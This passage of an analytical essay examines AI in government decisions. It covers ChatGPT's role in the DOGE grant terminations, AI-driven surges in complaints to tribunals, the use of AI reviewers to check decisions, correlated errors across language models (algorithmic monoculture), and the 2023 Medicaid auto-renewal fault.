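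ChatGPT's role came out through the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. In May 2026 she ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

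People did most of the harm here. Fox had already searched the grants for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". ChatGPT did not save much time. Its answers fill about 1,160 rows of a spreadsheet, and two people spending five minutes on each row could have read the grant descriptions in little more than a week. Assessing the full applications would have taken far longer, but Fox and Cavanaugh never meant to do that. The rival explanation, that bad rules and officials who ignored warnings cause the harm, fits this case better than it fits Robodebt.

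### Cheap checks as well as cheap decisions

AI can also make checking easier. Before any family lost child benefit, a capable model might have done the payroll check that HMRC thought too complicated for its temporary staff. It could also send employers the requests for pay details that Robodebt's managers stopped sending, and do so for every case.

An agency could therefore decide cases faster without the same loss of care. But if it is judged by how much it recovers, it could also use the savings to pursue weaker cases.

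A model could also do more to reach people, by telephoning them or writing in their own language. When Deanna Amato did not answer letters sent to her old address, a model could have asked her employers for the payslips that Centrelink obtained only after she sued.

If the agency treats silence as proof of a debt, a better letter will get more people to reply but won't protect those who still don't. The humanities researchers had no chance to respond before their grants ended. The agency or the legislature decides whether silence counts against someone, however capable the AI is.

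### AI for the people who complain

People who receive a wrong decision can use AI too. A chatbot could have pointed out that Khadija Cole's notice listed identical wages for 13 weeks, explained what that probably meant and drafted an appeal. Such help could shorten the detection lag, because more people would object, and sooner.

Complaints and lawsuits are rising. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, people without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of civil cases in US federal courts for many years and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. The 2025 share came to 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise.

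Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The increase in cases came in types that depend on fairly formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and not in patent or securities cases. This pattern is consistent with AI having caused the increase, though Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that it did.

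The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent. The Ombudsman believes this is partly because AI tools recommend the office. Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent. In Australia, the financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.

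Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, received 44,039 applications in the first ten months of 2025–26, almost as many as in all of the previous year, which had been a record. The commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) lists AI as one of several pressures on the tribunal. Its president, Adam Hatcher, considers AI the main cause of the increase, calling this "the only reasonable inference" in a speech reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, also found rising caseloads at the main British complaints bodies, but described the evidence linking the increase to AI as circumstantial and anecdotal.

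These figures cover all kinds of disputes, so they don't show whether AI helps people expose a faulty government system. The earlier complaint model suggests when it might. In that model, an agency makes 6,000 wrong decisions a week and reacts to the 500th complaint. The table assumes that AI triples the share of people who complain and halves the time they take to do so, then adds a queue.

| | Without AI | With AI, complaints read at once | With AI, 12-week queue |
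|---|---|---|---|
| Share of affected people who complain | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Weeks from decision to someone reading the complaint | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions by the time of the alarm | 58,000 | About 27,300 | About 99,300 |

Most of the improvement comes from people complaining sooner. If three times as many complained but still took eight weeks, the agency would have made about 51,300 wrong decisions, not many fewer than before. Any queue longer than about five weeks would erase the improvement, and British benefit appeals already take around eight months.

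AI-written complaints may also be harder to learn from. The Australian financial authority finds they sometimes include inaccurate material or legal arguments that don't apply. In US courts, Shah and Levy found that cases brought without lawyers were not ending any sooner, while each court was handling far more paperwork from them. By mid-2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases was 158 per cent above its average before AI. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports some evidence that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often.

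Even a complaint that fails can be a useful warning. If 300 people object to the same calculation, someone should check it, even if all 300 letters are badly argued. AI could sort complaints by reason, which nobody did for Robodebt's tribunal cases.

To manage the flood of complaints, the Fair Work Commission is testing a scheme in which staff contact the parties within 14 days and try to settle suitable disputes informally. Since 20 October 2026, people who use AI to prepare documents have also had to disclose this and verify the content (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). Verification should remove some invented arguments, but a strict rule could also deter people who couldn't have written a complaint without help. Rosenbaum notes that AI may be especially useful to people who are less proficient in English. These people may also find an official letter particularly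 hard to answer.

### Could AI replace the lost human check?

An agency could use a second AI system to review the first one's decisions. The second system could look for missing facts, notice absurd results and object, as staff used to. Unlike Cigna's doctors, it would also have time to read every file. But it would not restore the old limit on how many decisions the agency could make, because it could work as fast as the system it was checking.

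A reviewer's value depends on what information it has that the first system lacks. Suppose an averaging rule produces 6,000 false debts a week. A reviewer that checks pay with employers and catches 80 per cent of the errors would leave 1,200. A reviewer that uses the same rule and the same tax record would calculate the same average and approve all 6,000. Michigan's human investigators made the same mistake when they accepted averaged wages as real.

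An AI reviewer should therefore work from the statute, not the agency's operating instructions, and gather its own evidence. It also needs a way to report that the rule itself is wrong, and the power to hold a case until a person has looked at it. Using a different company's model may help too, though less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

The Fair Work Commission is developing a more modest AI reviewer, which would check proposed workplace agreements and flag possible problems to specialist staff. A tribunal member would still make every decision, but staff may gradually stop looking for problems the tool has not flagged.

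An agency could test an AI reviewer with pairs of cases, as Yang and Wang did with mechanics problems. In one pair, the first person earns A$26,000 evenly over the year, while the second earns the same total by December and then claims benefits. Their tax records are identical, but their payslips differ. The reviewer fails if it approves the same debt for both people or rejects every debt. The agency would need to repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the form changed. It would also need to do so from time to time when nothing seemed to have changed, given how far Opus 5's results fell between one run and the next.

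## Would institutions that share AI models make the same mistakes together?

Agencies, banks and employers that want to use a language model will probably choose one from the same handful of companies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term draws a comparison with farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

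Sharing AI models could do harm in two ways. The same fault could appear in many places at once and affect more people. Or the same person could be refused everywhere, because each institution makes the same mistake.

### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan found a further problem that can arise even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either staff.

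If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had used its own staff, it could often have had their first choice, which is an advantage under some common assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has filled one of two posts. It can take the next name on its list, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. A fresh ranking gives a better result on average because it doesn't repeat the mistakes in the first one.

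If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the staff, one firm may therefore do better to keep using its own staff. If the algorithm's advantage is somewhat larger, each firm does better by choosing it, whatever the other does. But the two people hired can then be worse overall than if both firms had used their own staff. In one example with three candidates, the loss was about 4 per cent. The loss disappears once the algorithm is much more accurate, and it never arises under another standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

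This result matters less for benefits than for hiring, because agencies don't compete for claimants. If a shared system is more accurate than the ones it replaces, the agencies will make fewer wrong decisions in total. The remaining concerns are who is harmed by the errors and whether anyone else can correct them.

### Ten institutions

Creel and Hellman addressed that concern in the philosophy paper *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). An employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does limited harm if the next employer may judge differently. But if every employer applies the same arbitrary rule, the person cannot get a job.

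Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to ten institutions, and each institution wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them. The table shows what happens if the institutions make errors independently, if a tenth of each institution's errors come from a fault they all share, and if they all make exactly the same errors.

| | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
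| Wrong refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People wrongly refused at least once | About 4,000 | About 3,700 | 500 |
| People refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | About 50 | 500 |

With independent errors, the chance that all ten institutions refuse a given person is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in ten trillion. With identical errors, it is 5 per cent. The number of wrong decisions is the same, but identical errors all fall on the same 500 people, and no other institution corrects them. The middle column shows that even a small shared fault can lead all ten institutions to refuse the same person.

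Someone who needs one job or one loan is clearly better off when institutions make different mistakes, since nearly everyone then gets an offer from somewhere. A benefit claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. Their second chance is an appeal, so a shared model would hurt them most if the agency and the tribunal both relied on it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A score of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. If two institutions each have a 5 per cent error rate, both would fail 0.25 per cent of people by chance, so identical errors would give a score of 20. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that more people are harmed. Two identical systems that each fail one person in 1,000 would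 score 1,000, even though they fail a smaller share of people than the first pair.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Institutions could use models from different companies, but that helps only if the models make mistakes on different cases. The evidence suggests that the models' errors are correlated, meaning they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

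*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices.

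Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying from a different company doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

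Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met might also choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree more than expected can change drastically with the choice of baseline, models and questions. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that models are more alike than human officials, who can also share a mistake, as Norway's caseworkers and judges did.

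*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions if their mistakes were independent. If the real figure is 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, the basic score is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

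They also had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. But a regulator that checks an agency's decisions with another company's model should not assume the check is independent.

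Both studies tested models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them, which could still leave fewer people shut out. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, and 40 per cent of one model's errors are also the other's. Both models then fail the same 4 per cent of people. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent and the overlap doubles to 80 per cent, both fail the same 1.6 per cent.

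### Tests with job applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of people would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of these people were unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent is not a measure of error.

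The results differed when each firm had one post to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. A firm still has to hire someone, so shared rankings mainly change who gets the jobs. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred if every firm used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants could choose among several offers. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired when all the firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when they chose at random.

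In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested newer models from ten developers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, without changing the qualifications. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. They ran the test on each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want.

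Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgement, since the post-trained models' choices depended more on skills and experience. Better judgement can increase exclusion because ten perfect judges would always agree, and so would exclude the weaker candidate in every pair.

The age finding is more worrying because the older and younger applicants had the same qualifications. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. Human employers also discriminate, but some do so much more than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected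 by one firm might therefore be treated more fairly by another.

The models in this test were small enough to run on a single chip, and they saw short profiles instead of full CVs. They also all had the same instructions, whereas real employers would give different ones.

### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

More than half of American states made the same mistake with Medicaid in 2023, without using a language model. Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, and each state runs its own programme. During the pandemic, states received extra federal money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled. From April 2023 they could remove people again, and they began checking which of the more than 80 million members still qualified.

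Federal rules require states to first try to renew each person's Medicaid coverage automatically, using data they already hold, such as wage records, and to send a form only if that fails. But many states' systems checked eligibility for the household as a whole instead of for each person. Suppose a mother now earns too much for Medicaid but her two children still qualify, because states set higher income limits for children. A correct check would renew the children's coverage automatically. The household check fails all three, so the state sends a form, and if the mother doesn't return it, her children lose their insurance.

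The fault came to light that August, when an investigation by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, found it in several states, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). CMS wrote to every state on 30 August. Three weeks later, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states had reported the problem and that nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back. The 30 were in fact 29 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?*

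The final numbers were slightly lower. GAO (2024), Congress's auditor, counted 29 states with the fault and about 420,000 people who lost coverage in 28 of them. The other state fixed the fault before anyone lost coverage. Everyone affected was insured again by January 2024.

The states could have made the same mistake without sharing a program. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, so the state's systems checked households instead. Other states also wrongly believed they were complying.

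Shared suppliers may have contributed. The consulting firm Deloitte had contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states, which together had 53 million Medicaid members when the checks restarted, according to The Texas Tribune. This does not show that Deloitte's systems caused the household fault. A simple first test would be to compare how common the fault was in those 25 states and in the others.

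Differences between the states limited the damage, since about 20 did not report the fault. A single national system would have had the fault everywhere or nowhere. But separate systems can still make large errors. GAO also reports that faults in Texas's own system wrongly removed about 100,000 people, nearly a quarter as many as the household check removed in 28 states.

### Would differences between institutions limit the damage?

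Two agencies with the same model may still make different mistakes, because they use it with different data, instructions and procedures. Bommasani and colleagues found some support for this. When developers built systems on the same underlying model, whether those systems failed more of the same people depended on how the developers adapted the model. Systems that shared training data, however, reliably failed more of the same people. In Yang and Wang's engineering test, changing the answer form made some models reject far more of the impossible problems.

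This protection is weaker when institutions also buy their instructions and procedures from the same supplier. In 2021 about 700 companies, including over 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, used HireVue's hiring software. Suppliers may tailor their products to each client, but clients that accept the standard settings will probably make the same mistakes.

An institution could deliberately choose a model that others don't use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but accepts that several algorithms provide better information than one, as long as each is as good as the single algorithm would have been. That condition matters because a benefits agency that chose a worse model for the sake of variety would make more wrong decisions, and its claimants could not go to another agency.

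Sharing also lets a supplier correct a fault for every customer at once. The states had made the same mistake in separate systems, so each had to make its own repair, and in April 2024 some were still checking people by hand. Even with a shared system, a repair only changes future decisions, so each institution would still have to find the people it had already harmed.

Slow adoption could help too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than technical progress, will limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, institutions will adopt a model one after another, and the first users could discover its faults before the rest start using it. They do not make this last point themselves, but it follows naturally from their argument.

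Suppose ten agencies plan to use the same model, which has a fault that takes eight weeks to discover. If they start three months apart, the first agency can warn the other nine before they begin using it. If they all start in the same month, the fault affects claimants at all ten.

The argument depends on the first agency noticing the fault and admitting it. Robodebt's managers were unlikely to warn others about a problem they denied having. Some faults also stay hidden for years. States had long been required to check each person separately, but CMS had not noticed that so many were failing to do so.

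Adoption isn't slow everywhere, either. Bone and colleagues cite surveys finding that 62 per cent of British companies use AI in hiring, though they don't necessarily let it decide whom to hire. And once institutions have adopted a model, their supplier can update it for all of them on the same day, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty security update. Slow adoption protects people from faults in the first version, but later versions also need to be released in stages.

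### The missing field data

The studies of language models used exam questions, simulated markets and invented candidates. Researchers know much less about how often deployed systems fail the same real people. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that researchers have done little to compare results across firms. An audit of one firm can't show whether competitors also reject the people that firm wrongly rejects.

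Measuring shared mistakes would require records of what happened to the same person at several institutions, which are hard to get because of privacy law and commercial secrecy. It would also require knowing which rejections were wrong. In hiring, people disagree about who deserved the job. Wrong rejections are easier to identify in benefits decisions, because the law defines who qualifies and a full human check can usually establish the right answer.

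Researchers would also need to compare AI models with human officials. If officials at ten agencies already make many of the same mistakes, replacing them with one model might change little. The studies also don't report which models, versions and instructions public agencies use, so nobody can say how close those agencies are to a monoculture.

A regulator could check whether agencies' systems make the same mistakes without using any personal records. Bone and colleagues suggest standard, centrally run audits that measure how far different firms' biases overlap. For benefits, the regulator could write 200 test cases with known answers, including families like the one in the Medicaid example, and run them through each agency's complete system. If ten agencies each got 5 per cent of the cases wrong independently, the regulator should expect fewer than one case that five or more agencies got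 wrong. Several such cases would point to a shared fault, and the regulator would know which rule to examine first.
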